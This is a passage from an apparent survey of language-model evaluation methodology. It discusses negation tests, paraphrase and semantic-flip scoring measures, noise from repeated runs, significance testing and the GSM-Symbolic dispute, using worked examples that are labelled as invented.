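| Llama 3.1 8B | text only | text only | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | text only | text only | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% | 42.4% |
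| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% | 54.8% |

The models repeated their answers 37% to 71% of the time, with Llama 3.1 the highest at 71.1% on text. When they did change an answer, the new one was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. For example, they replaced Madrid with another city.

The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question when they had given that answer with higher probability, although the strength of this link varied. Models also gave some answers to negated questions especially often. For example, a model that often replied "Paris" to questions about what is not a capital was especially likely to get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong. When the original answer was one of these frequent replies, models changed it less often in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could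 compare.

### The proposed mechanism

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces its answer. They report that after a "not", some heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", while others strengthen the general category of cities. Certain neurons also lower the score of "Madrid" and favour a candidate such as "Paris". These neurons tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was.

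On this account, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a default alternative, without using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. It would therefore fail when the suppression is too weak or when the default is the answer it should avoid.

One attention head in Gemma 3 12B fits the account well. After negation, the share of its attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer.

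Interventions give stronger evidence because they change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its answer. In cases where the model had handled negation correctly, Yoon and colleagues reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the "not". This moved the model's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% when they reset randomly chosen components.

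They also tried to repair 606 cases in which Gemma had repeated its answer:

| Intervention | Cases still repeating the original answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Block what five heads carry from words such as "Spain" | 94.9% |
| Double the change that negation causes in 256 neurons | 58.6% |
| Both | 57.6% |

The neurons account for nearly all of the improvement. In a separate test on successful cases, doubling the neurons' response greatly lowered the probability of the original answer and slightly lowered that of the alternative. This is good evidence for suppression, but it suggests that the weakened retrieval of "Madrid" contributes only slightly to these failures. More than half of the failures persisted after both interventions, as in the other three models.

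The link with confidence remains unexplained. If a model keeps its confident answers after the edit because it retrieves them more strongly, the relevant heads should support the original answer more in failed cases than in successful ones. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in the smallest model the heads supported the original answer less in failed cases.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had proposed a different cause in May. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The models scored the right word higher in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation but in only 45% to 58% of those with it (guessing would give 50%). But adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction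 at least 95% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models process negation correctly, but that attention heads in later layers then promote words commonly associated with the subject, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences, which somewhat inflates the reported accuracy. They also found that the models mainly build a representation of "not an amphibian", and that suppression plays a secondary role.

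The two accounts could both be partly right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the fault to the correction itself, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a separate process that overrides the correction. Strengthening the correction or removing the overriding process would help in either case, so the partial success of each intervention is not evidence for one account over the other.

### How a reader might take the question

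"What is not the capital of Spain?" fails two requirements for a good flip, because it has thousands of correct answers and hardly anyone would ask it. A reader might well assume the "not" is a mistake and answer "Madrid".

The checks on the dataset could not rule this out. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to judge grammar and ignore whether a question was natural or plausible in conversation, and three of the researchers rated 240 questions on the same criteria. Nobody answered the questions as a test subject, so there is no human repetition rate to compare with the models' 37% to 71%.

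That rate might not be close to zero. Webson and Pavlick misjudged how people would respond to an irrelevant remark, and people also make plain mistakes. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that human accuracy on a comprehension test fell below GPT-4's when people could not reread the text.

Under either explanation, a model would repeat its answer more often when it is more confident. Strong support for "Madrid" could outweigh a weak correction, but a model that is sure about Madrid also has more reason to suppose that the questioner mistyped. The ranking of the models is a little more informative. If the test measured the ability to understand "not", the strongest models should clearly do best. But Gemma 3 27B changed its answers more often than Claude Sonnet 5, and on the text benchmarks the small OLMo 3 changed its answers more often than GPT-5.6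 Luna. Within the Gemma family, though, larger models did better, as one would expect if ability mattered.

Comparing the four forms of negation would help, because few people write "by no means" by accident, but the published results average over the forms. Zhou and colleagues used sentences that are less open to this objection, since "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has an obvious purpose. Small open models still did little better than guessing on them, which suggests that such models have real difficulty with negation when they must answer immediately.

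Whether the same applies to the stronger models depends partly on whether they could reason before answering. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 could. Their internal analysis looks at an open model as it starts its answer, directly after the question, so it describes how the model handles negation without writing out its reasoning first.

### Negation with its meaning spelled out

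A month earlier, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested negation by changing which reading of "not" the model must use. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, consists of statements such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", often arranged in loops like the one the two lamps form. The prompt specifies one of four readings, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

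| Reading | How it treats a statement | Is lamp A on? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | True if it holds in at least one consistent arrangement | Yes |
| Skeptical | True only if it holds in every consistent arrangement | No |
| Well-founded | Undefined if its truth depends on an unresolved loop of "nots" | Cannot be determined |
| Negation as failure | False if every attempt to prove it fails, but here the attempt never ends | Cannot be determined |

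Gardner and colleagues had doubted that software could write good flips, because the software would usually need to be able to do the task already. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by using logic programs, for which existing solvers can calculate the correct answer under each reading. Their main set has 120 groups of rules and 480 prompts that state which reading to use.

Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 correctly. The older o4-mini scored 81% on the well-founded reading and at least 98% on the others. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Reordering the rules doesn't change the correct answer, but it changed the open models' answers in more than half of cases, Sonnet 5's in 1%, and Sol's in none.

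Thirty of the groups show how a flip can expose a lucky answer. They contain a loop of three "nots" that has no consistent arrangement. The correct answer is "no" under the credulous reading and "yes" under the skeptical one, because a statement about every arrangement is automatically true when there are none. Qwen2.5-coder, one of the open models, got 23 of the 30 right under the skeptical reading but only three under the credulous one. Only one of its 23 correct answers included the fact that no arrangement exists. It had apparently followed the rules forward to "yes" without detecting the loop.

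Bao and colleagues also posed the 120 problems without naming a reading. Sonnet 5 and Sol gave the same answers to all of them, but those answers did not consistently match any of the four readings. Both models answered "yes" when that was correct in every consistent arrangement, and otherwise said that the answer could not be determined. This policy is sensible, but an evaluator with one reading in mind would have marked many of the answers wrong.

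The two studies differ in more than the clarity of the instruction:

| | Yoon and colleagues, October | Bao and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "not" | Left to the model | Specified in the prompt |
| Why anyone would ask | Unclear | A logic exercise |
| Acceptable answers | Any different answer, ideally of the same kind | One of three options |
| Working before the answer | Not reported | Present in the published samples |
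| Competing answer | The correct answer to the original question | None supplied |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Changed its answer in 60.3% of cases | 100% correct |

Sonnet 5 is the only model that took both main tests, since GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models. Its perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply an explicit definition of negation, so its repetitions in October do not come from a general inability to process "not". The score covers only artificial rules of a single size. Sonnet 5 made no errors on 120 groups of these rules, but its true error rate on such groups could still be as high as about 2.5%.

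The October study supports the claim that current models, given a bare negated question, often answer as if the negation weren't there. Remembered facts cannot be the whole reason, because Sonnet 5 also repeated its answers when the questions were about invented people and places, a third of the time on PhantomWiki and almost two-thirds on SynthWorlds. But the study cannot show how often the model failed to process the negation and how often it guessed that the questioner meant something else.

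A more natural flip would help to separate these explanations. "Name a city that is the capital of Spain" and "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" differ by one word, and the second is a reasonable request. Evaluators could give it and the odd October wording to the same models, with and without reasoning, and to people. If the models repeated "Madrid" only after the October wording, and people often did too, most of the October repetitions would be due to how the question was interpreted. If the models also answered "Madrid" to the natural request while people did not, the problem would be how the models handle negation.

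## Scoring families of variants

After a model has answered a set of base tasks and their variants, evaluators can summarize the results in several ways, and the summaries can point to different conclusions. Suppose a model has answered 100 base tasks and one paraphrase of each (the numbers are invented):

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
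| Base task wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Five common measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 80 of 100 | 80% | How well does the model do on the original wording? |
| Variant accuracy | 72 of 100 | 72% | How well does it do on the new wording? |
| Gap | 80 − 72 | 8 points | How different would the score be if the benchmark had used the new wording? |
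| Joint score | 68 of 100 | 68% | On how many tasks does the model succeed in both wordings? |
| Loss rate | 12 of 80 | 15% | When the model gets the base task right, how often does it fail the paraphrase? |

The 8-point gap is the difference between the 12 tasks the model lost on the paraphrase and the 4 it gained. If it had lost 28 and gained 20, the gap would be the same, but the joint score would be 52% and the loss rate 35%.

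Some evaluators report a ratio instead of the gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. The model above would score 0.90 (72/80), and so would a model whose accuracy fell from 20% to 18%. Like the gap, the ratio depends only on the two overall accuracies.

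### When to use an average, a worst case or a range

When a task has several paraphrases, evaluators also have to decide how to combine the scores. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many versions of each instruction. They proposed different measures for different users, such as model developers and people who build products with the models.

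The average score across wordings is the natural estimate of how a model will do when many people phrase the same request in their own ways. A product developer who writes the instruction once may care more about the best wording, but should confirm its score on new items, because the highest score among many wordings is partly due to luck. The range of scores is useful for comparing models. If one model scores between 70% and 78% depending on the wording, and another between 73% and 80%, a test with a single wording could put either ahead.

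The worst case matters most when a single failure is very harmful. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

A worst case can mean the worst wording for the whole benchmark or for each task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses the first. For each type of change, it reports the drop from the original benchmark to its lowest-scoring version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. With paraphrasing, the drop was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. With typos and similar damage to words, it was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so its drops might be smaller in normal use.

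A joint score takes the model's worst result on each task, so it is stricter than the score on whichever wording does worse overall. In the 100 pairs, accuracy on the worse wording is 72%, but the joint score is 68%. The joint score can fall much further with more wordings, as Phi-4's did with about 20 per problem. Adding wordings tends to lower worst-case scores and widen ranges, so these measures are comparable only between models tested on the same number of wordings.

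### Why joint scores fall as families grow

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every wording and each family has four members. If its errors all fall in the same families, it gets 90% of families entirely right. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The lowest possible score is 60%, which occurs when no family contains more than one error.

The independence baseline falls quickly with the size of the family:

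| Accuracy on each wording | Families of 2 | Families of 4 | Families of 6 | Families of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 67% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 12% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% | 1% |

A low joint score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is sensitive to wording. A model that randomly gets one answer in ten wrong would also score 66% if the evaluator asked it each question four times in identical words.

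How often a model's answers change also depends on its accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions asked with the options in different orders. A model's answer can change between orders only if it is wrong at least once, which limits the share of questions with a changed answer to *K*(1 − *A*), where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. With four options and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%, so an accurate model will look steady partly because few of its answers can change. The study also compared reordering the options with repeating the question unchanged. gpt-6-luna was the only model whose answers changed more often with reordering than with repetition by a margin that chance would not easily explain.

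A joint score is easier to interpret when it is reported with its baseline. For the 100 pairs, the baseline is 0.80 × 0.72, or 58%, and the highest possible joint score is 72%, the lower of the two accuracies. The observed 68% is much closer to the maximum, so most of the errors are on tasks that the model fails in both wordings.

Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement, puts this comparison on a common scale:

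κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The model gets both wordings right or both wrong in 84 of the 100 pairs. If its errors on the two wordings were unrelated, this would happen in about 63 pairs, so κ is 0.57. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), which discusses using κ to compare two classifiers' errors, warns that κ still depends on the classifiers' accuracies. The value of κ cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ (the maximum here is 0.78), and it is undefined when both are perfect.

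For semantic flips, a joint score below the baseline is the warning sign, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions cannot get both right. The parser tested on contrast sets had such a score.

### How much of FormInv's spread comes from accuracy

FormInv, the set of reworded theorems by Thomas and Thomas, shows how far a joint score can repeat differences in accuracy. Its Semantic Consistency Rate is the share of theorems that a model judges correctly in every wording, and it ranged from 50% to 82% across nine models. The table compares five of them with a rough baseline, accuracy to the sixth power, because each theorem has about six paraphrases:

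| Model | Accuracy | Semantic Consistency Rate | Rough baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 40% |

Haiku's score is 32 points below DeepSeek's, but the baseline alone predicts a difference of about 40. Thomas and Thomas reached the same conclusion more carefully by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks among all its items 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. Shuffling kept each model's accuracy but removed any tendency for errors to fall on the same theorem. The shuffled scores still differed by 40.3 points across models, so accuracy accounts for most of the observed spread.

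The real scores were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. A model that fails one wording of a theorem is therefore more likely than chance to fail another. This is evidence that some theorems are hard for a model however they are worded.

To compare models on theorems they seemed to know, Thomas and Thomas defined the Conditional Inconsistency Rate. It is the percentage of theorems judged correctly in their original wording that the model then misjudges in at least one valid paraphrase. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, the rate was 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (18 theorems) and 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 (two theorems). On a larger set, which had 84 such theorems, the rates were 41.7% and 9.5%.

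Contrary to what Thomas and Thomas argue, this only partly removes the problem of compounding errors. All the models start from the same theorems, but a theorem still counts as lost if a model fails even one of about six paraphrases. Thomas and Thomas report accuracies of 87% to 97% on the items for the 43 theorems. If a model's errors were unrelated, it would lose about 57% of the theorems at 87% accuracy per paraphrase and about 17% at 97%. This 40-point difference is close to the 37 points they observed.

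Haiku did fail many paraphrases of theorems it had first judged correctly, but the ninefold difference between its 41.9% and DeepSeek's 4.7% exaggerates how much more often it fails a given paraphrase. If the two models are at opposite ends of the accuracy range, their error rates per paraphrase are about 13% and 3%, roughly a fourfold difference. Evaluators can avoid this exaggeration by also reporting the average share of paraphrases that a model fails on the tasks it first got right.

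### Whether one correct answer shows knowledge

A loss rate can overstate the effect of rewording, because some of the model's original correct answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 80 out of 100 theorems and guesses "true" or "false" on the rest. It will get about 90 right in the original wording, ten of them by luck. Nearly all of those ten will fail at least one of six paraphrases, because the chance of guessing all six correctly is 1 in 64. The loss rate will be about 11%, even though rewording never affects a theorem the model knows.

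Requiring several correct answers reduces the problem. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options would get ten out of ten right only about once in ten million attempts. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out with true-or-false questions. If a theorem counts as known only after three correct answers, two or three of the 20 guessed theorems will still count as known, and the loss rate in the example will be about 3%.

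The answers have to be independent for this to work. A model set to give the same output every time will repeat a lucky answer, so the evaluator needs different wordings. Some wordings can decide which tasks count as known, and the others can measure the loss. However, the stricter selection also discards tasks for which the model has the knowledge but answers correctly in only some wordings. Evaluators should therefore report the loss rate with and without this selection.

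Thomas and Thomas addressed a related source of luck by collecting eight answers to each item, with some randomness in the output. They called a loss systematic if the model answered a paraphrase correctly in at most a quarter of its attempts. The rate of systematic losses was 35.4% for Haiku and 10.6% for Sonnet. Including less regular losses raised these rates only to 37.5% and 12.8%, so random slips on the paraphrases explain little of the result. But consistently getting a paraphrase wrong does not prove that the model had good grounds for its right answer to the original.

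A single loss rate also combines uncertain answers with confident ones. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a mildly worded opposing opinion from a user had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on those where it was certain. Even so, answers the model had been certain of made up about half of all the changes in the most affected models. Paraphrases may have different effects, but grouping tasks by the model's initial confidence would show whether rewording mainly affects answers that were already uncertain.

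### The share of variation due to wording

Another approach measures how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from wording and how much from some tasks being harder than others. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) does this with 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the model must decide whether learning that the ball fell in the gutter makes a strike more or less likely.

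Let *p* be the share of wordings in a family that the model gets right, and *A* its accuracy overall. Paraphrastic consistency is the chance that two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong:

consistency = 1 − average of 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of a set of right and wrong marks is *A*(1 − *A*). The part that arises within families is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), so

share due to wording = average of *p*(1 − *p*) / [*A*(1 − *A*)]

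The measure separates models that have the same accuracy. In each of these invented cases, a model answers five wordings of each of five problems:

| Right answers in each family | Accuracy | Joint score | Consistency | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 80% | 60% | 81% | 60% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 0% | 68% | 100% |

The last column shows a share of variance, not the share of errors that better wording could prevent. In the middle row, the share of variance is 60%, but all five errors are on problems that the model solves in another wording.

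The formula also overstates consistency when families are small, because it compares each wording with itself as well as with the others. For the 100 pairs, it gives a consistency of 92%, although the model's results on the two wordings match in only 84. Comparing only different wordings removes this bias. The bias is smaller in Srikanth and colleagues' data, where families average seven or eight paraphrases.

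RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, had a consistency of about 90%. On three of the four datasets, it was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people, which were more varied. Tests that use generated paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much wording affects a model. The study also used a loose definition of a paraphrase. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount" because both support the same conclusion.

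Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in the same way in *Brittlebench* and report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of it for some models. They ran each prompt once, so their figure includes random variation in output as well as the effects of wording, and they describe it as an upper bound.

Even when accurately estimated, the share of variance due to wording can be one half for models that behave very differently. Given two wordings of a task, a model with 60% accuracy and that share gets one right and the other wrong 24% of the time, while a model with 98% accuracy does so only about 2% of the time because its scores vary so little overall. The share is therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy appears beside it.

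### Changes that averages hide

Paraphrasing SimpleQA questions changed many of GPT-4.1's verdicts but barely changed its average, and other kinds of edit can have the same effect. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems by changing words such as "or" to "and", or "left" to "right". They used a logic solver to select edits that left the correct answer unchanged. These edits change what the problem states, so they are not paraphrases, but a competent model should still give the same answer.

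On FOLIO, a set of problems about whether a conclusion follows from some premises, Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% before any edits and 82.1% after one edit. The published percentages correspond to 117 problems, 68 of which had a suitable edit. The model's result changed on 11 of those 68 (16%), with six going from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, for a net gain of one. The average also moved less because it included the 49 unedited problems, which kept their original answers.

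Rewording the answer options had a similar effect in the study by Janeiro and colleagues. When they scored each option by its most favourable wording, 149 English questions went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. The net loss of 47 questions lowered the score by only 1.9 points, which implies a total of about 2,500 questions, so roughly one result in ten changed.

Gains and losses can cancel exactly. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with the answer it gave most often across all wordings. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 by either method, but the two answers led to different results on 9.7% of the questions.

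Some of these changes may be random, and evaluators need to run the same wording repeatedly to find out how many. Changes that cancel out may not matter to someone choosing between models on overall accuracy. They matter more to someone who depends on the answer to a particular question, and to a researcher who wants to treat a correct answer as evidence of an ability.

### Reporting paraphrase and flip scores together

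Every original theorem in FormInv is true, so a model that always answered "true" would have a perfect Semantic Consistency Rate and would never go from a right answer to a wrong one when a theorem was reworded. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version, or semantic flip, of each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and then paraphrased both versions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every wording correctly for 74% of the true theorems and 86% of the false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 50% and 82%. Neither model just answered "true" every time, and both failed on more theorems by rejecting a true statement than by accepting a false one.

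These separate rates don't measure how often a model handled both versions of a theorem. Sonnet could have got every wording of both versions right for 60% to 74% of the theorems, and Haiku for 32% to 50%. Finding the exact figures requires a joint score over each theorem and its flip.

Thatikonda and colleagues also compared single edits that kept the correct answer with single edits that changed it. The first two columns of figures give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unedited FOLIO problems. The last column shows how often the model gave the old answer after an edit changed the correct one.

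| Model | Correct answer kept | Correct answer changed | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2% |

The small edits in the first column barely affect these models, but those in the second cause large losses for three of them. An evaluator who looked only at the first column would miss these losses. Averaging the two columns would hide the difference between them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, would have a moderate loss of about 10 points, which doesn't describe its performance on either kind of edit.

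The last column helps to explain the losses. Qwen3 4B lost almost as much as Gemma 3 27B but gave the old answer much less often, so more of its errors may come from difficulty with the edited problem. However, when there are only a few options, a wrong answer will match the old one fairly often by chance. Evaluators should separate flips where the model repeats its old answer from those where it gives a different wrong answer, and compare the number of repeats with the number expected by chance.

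Training can improve one score while worsening the other, which is another reason to track both. Synonym training did this to BERT, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in image classifiers trained to ignore small changes. Small edits changed what people saw in an image, but the classifiers provably gave the same answer as before.

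### A minimum report

Suppose each of the 100 base tasks also has a semantic flip. The model gets 62 flips right, 60 of them on tasks where it also got the base task right. A short report could then contain the following:

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the families | 100 base tasks, each with one paraphrase and one flip |
| Accuracy on each type | Base 80%, paraphrase 72%, flip 62% |
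| Tasks lost and gained on the paraphrase | 12 lost, 4 gained, for a gap of 8 points |
| Joint score for base and paraphrase, with its baseline and maximum | 68%, with a baseline of 58% and a maximum of 72% |
| Loss rate, with the counts behind it | 12 of 80, or 15% |
| Result on the flip when the base task was right | 60 correct, 15 repeated the old answer, 5 gave another wrong answer |
| Joint score for the whole family | Base, paraphrase and flip all right on 54% of tasks |

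When each task has several paraphrases, the report should also give the average score across wordings, the score on the worst wording and, for tasks the model first answered correctly, the average share of paraphrases it failed. Compositions need their own row, with a baseline calculated from the model's accuracy on the parts. If a task contains many items, as in ZEST, the report should also state the threshold for passing the task, such as the F1 of 90 used for C@90. Each figure needs a margin of error.

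Evaluators should also publish the result for every wording of every task. Other researchers can then remove a faulty paraphrase or choose a different measure without running the models again.

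## Separating a real gap from noise and grading errors

Random variation, grading errors and wrong answer keys can all produce a gap even when the variants are no harder for the model than the base tasks.

### Comparing rewording with repetition

Language models normally choose each piece of an answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable continuation. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that many reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found some variation even at 0. Possible causes include rounding differences and the way providers process several requests together.

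In the earlier table of 100 pairs, the model lost 12 tasks on the paraphrase and gained 4, so 16 results changed. If the evaluator reran the original wording and 10 results changed, only about six of the 16 changes would be due to the wording.

The loss rate needs the same comparison. If 5 of the 10 changes between runs go from right to wrong, the model loses 5 of its 80 correct answers, or 6%, without any rewording. The 15% loss rate on the paraphrases includes such losses.

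Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this comparison into a study of model graders, which are language models that mark other models' answers. They put each item to a grader four times, twice in each of two wordings, and calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

This subtraction can mislead when a model is very inconsistent. If a model answers "yes" or "no" at random, its answers match half the time whether or not the wording changes, so the subtraction gives zero and the model looks unaffected by rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions where a grader's repeated answers to the same wording matched less than 90% of the time. One grader looked less sensitive to wording inside agent software than when they called it directly, because agreement between its answers to the same wording had fallen even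 more than agreement between its answers to different wordings.

### Testing a gap between two wordings

If rewording made no overall difference to difficulty, each changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split between *b* losses and *c* gains is from even:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (12 − 4)² / (12 + 4) = 4.0

A value this large would occur about 4.6% of the time by chance (*p* ≈ 0.046), which is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But that percentage comes from a smooth curve that only roughly approximates the true probabilities when there are so few changes. Counting the possible outcomes of 16 coin tosses gives the exact figure, *p* ≈ 0.077, which is over the threshold.

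The gap is therefore significant by one test but not by the other. The exact test is safer with so few changes, and evaluators should choose a test before they see the results. A margin of error is more informative than either test result. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 0 to 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from negligible to twice the measured size.

Both versions of the test pair each paraphrase with its base task. If an evaluator instead treated the 80% and the 72% as scores on two unrelated sets of 100 questions, *p* would be about 0.19, because differences in difficulty between the questions would hide much of the effect.

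Like the gap itself, McNemar's test reflects only the net change. Finding out whether rewording affects individual answers requires the comparison with repeat runs.

### Testing several variants of each task

Cochran's *Q* extends McNemar's test to *k* wordings of each task. If *C* is the number of tasks the model gets right in a given wording, *R* the number of wordings it gets right for a given task, and *N* the total number of right answers, then

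*Q* = (*k* − 1)(*k*Σ*C*² − *N*²) / (*kN* − Σ*R*²)

With two wordings, this gives the same 4.0. Suppose the evaluator adds a second paraphrase, on which the model scores 74%. The model gets 64 tasks right in all three wordings, 10 in two, 14 in one and 12 in none. *Q* is then 4.33 and *p* is about 0.11, so the three scores do not differ significantly. The evaluator would be more likely to mistake chance for an effect if they tested every pair of wordings separately and reported the largest difference.

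Thomas and Thomas propose calculating *Q* separately for each of their 103 theorems to find those on which wording matters. With that many tests, some would pass the 5% threshold by chance, so they divide the threshold by 103, which lowers it to about 0.05%. The method also needs several answers to each wording, from repeat runs or from different models. With only one answer per wording, *Q* equals *k* − 1 whenever the answers are not all right or all wrong, so it can't be used to tell whether wording matters.

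Adding variants does not increase the amount of evidence as fast as it increases the number of answers, because a model that finds a problem hard in one version will probably find it hard in the others. If *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from some families being harder than others, then *n* families of *k* variants are worth about

*nk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent questions for estimating an average score. With 100 families of 50 variants and a *ρ* of one half, the 5,000 answers are worth only about 196. Comparing variants with their own base tasks removes much of this problem, but the effect of an alteration can also differ from family to family. Evaluators should therefore calculate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, keeping each family's answers together.

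### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

These choices of method were central to a dispute over a well-known study from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems. The new problems had different answers but required the same steps to solve.

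They tested 25 models and suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. Six of their results are shown here, with the fourth column calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Average on the 50 new sets | Original score's distance above that average, in standard deviations | With an irrelevant remark added |
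|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.3 | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.3 | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 1.7 | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 1.4 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that such variation is expected. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the standard deviation of Gemma2-9B's scores was 3. The variation does show that changing the numbers in a problem can change whether a model solves it, but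 occasional arithmetic slips, which people also make, would have the same effect.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also concluded that changing the names and numbers lowers scores. Three analyses of this drop reached different verdicts:

| Analysis | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, one-sample *t*-test | The 50 new scores with the original score, treated as exact | Significant for most models |
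| Ivanova and colleagues, Fisher's exact test | The two accuracies, as if the questions were unrelated | Of 25 models, 3 significantly worse and 1 significantly better |
| Długosz and colleagues, mixed model | Each original problem with its own variants | 8 of 20 models significantly affected |

The *t*-test overstates the evidence, because the original score comes from only 100 problems and has a wide margin of error of its own. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Fisher's test understates the evidence because, like the comparison that gave *p* ≈ 0.19, it ignores which variant belongs to which problem. Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual problems, so they could not pair each variant with its original.

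Two of the four significant differences in the reply may not be real. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new sets for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have identical figures. The most likely explanation is a copying error, which would affect both the apparent 24-point fall for Gemma-7B and the 14-point rise for Llama 3 8B.

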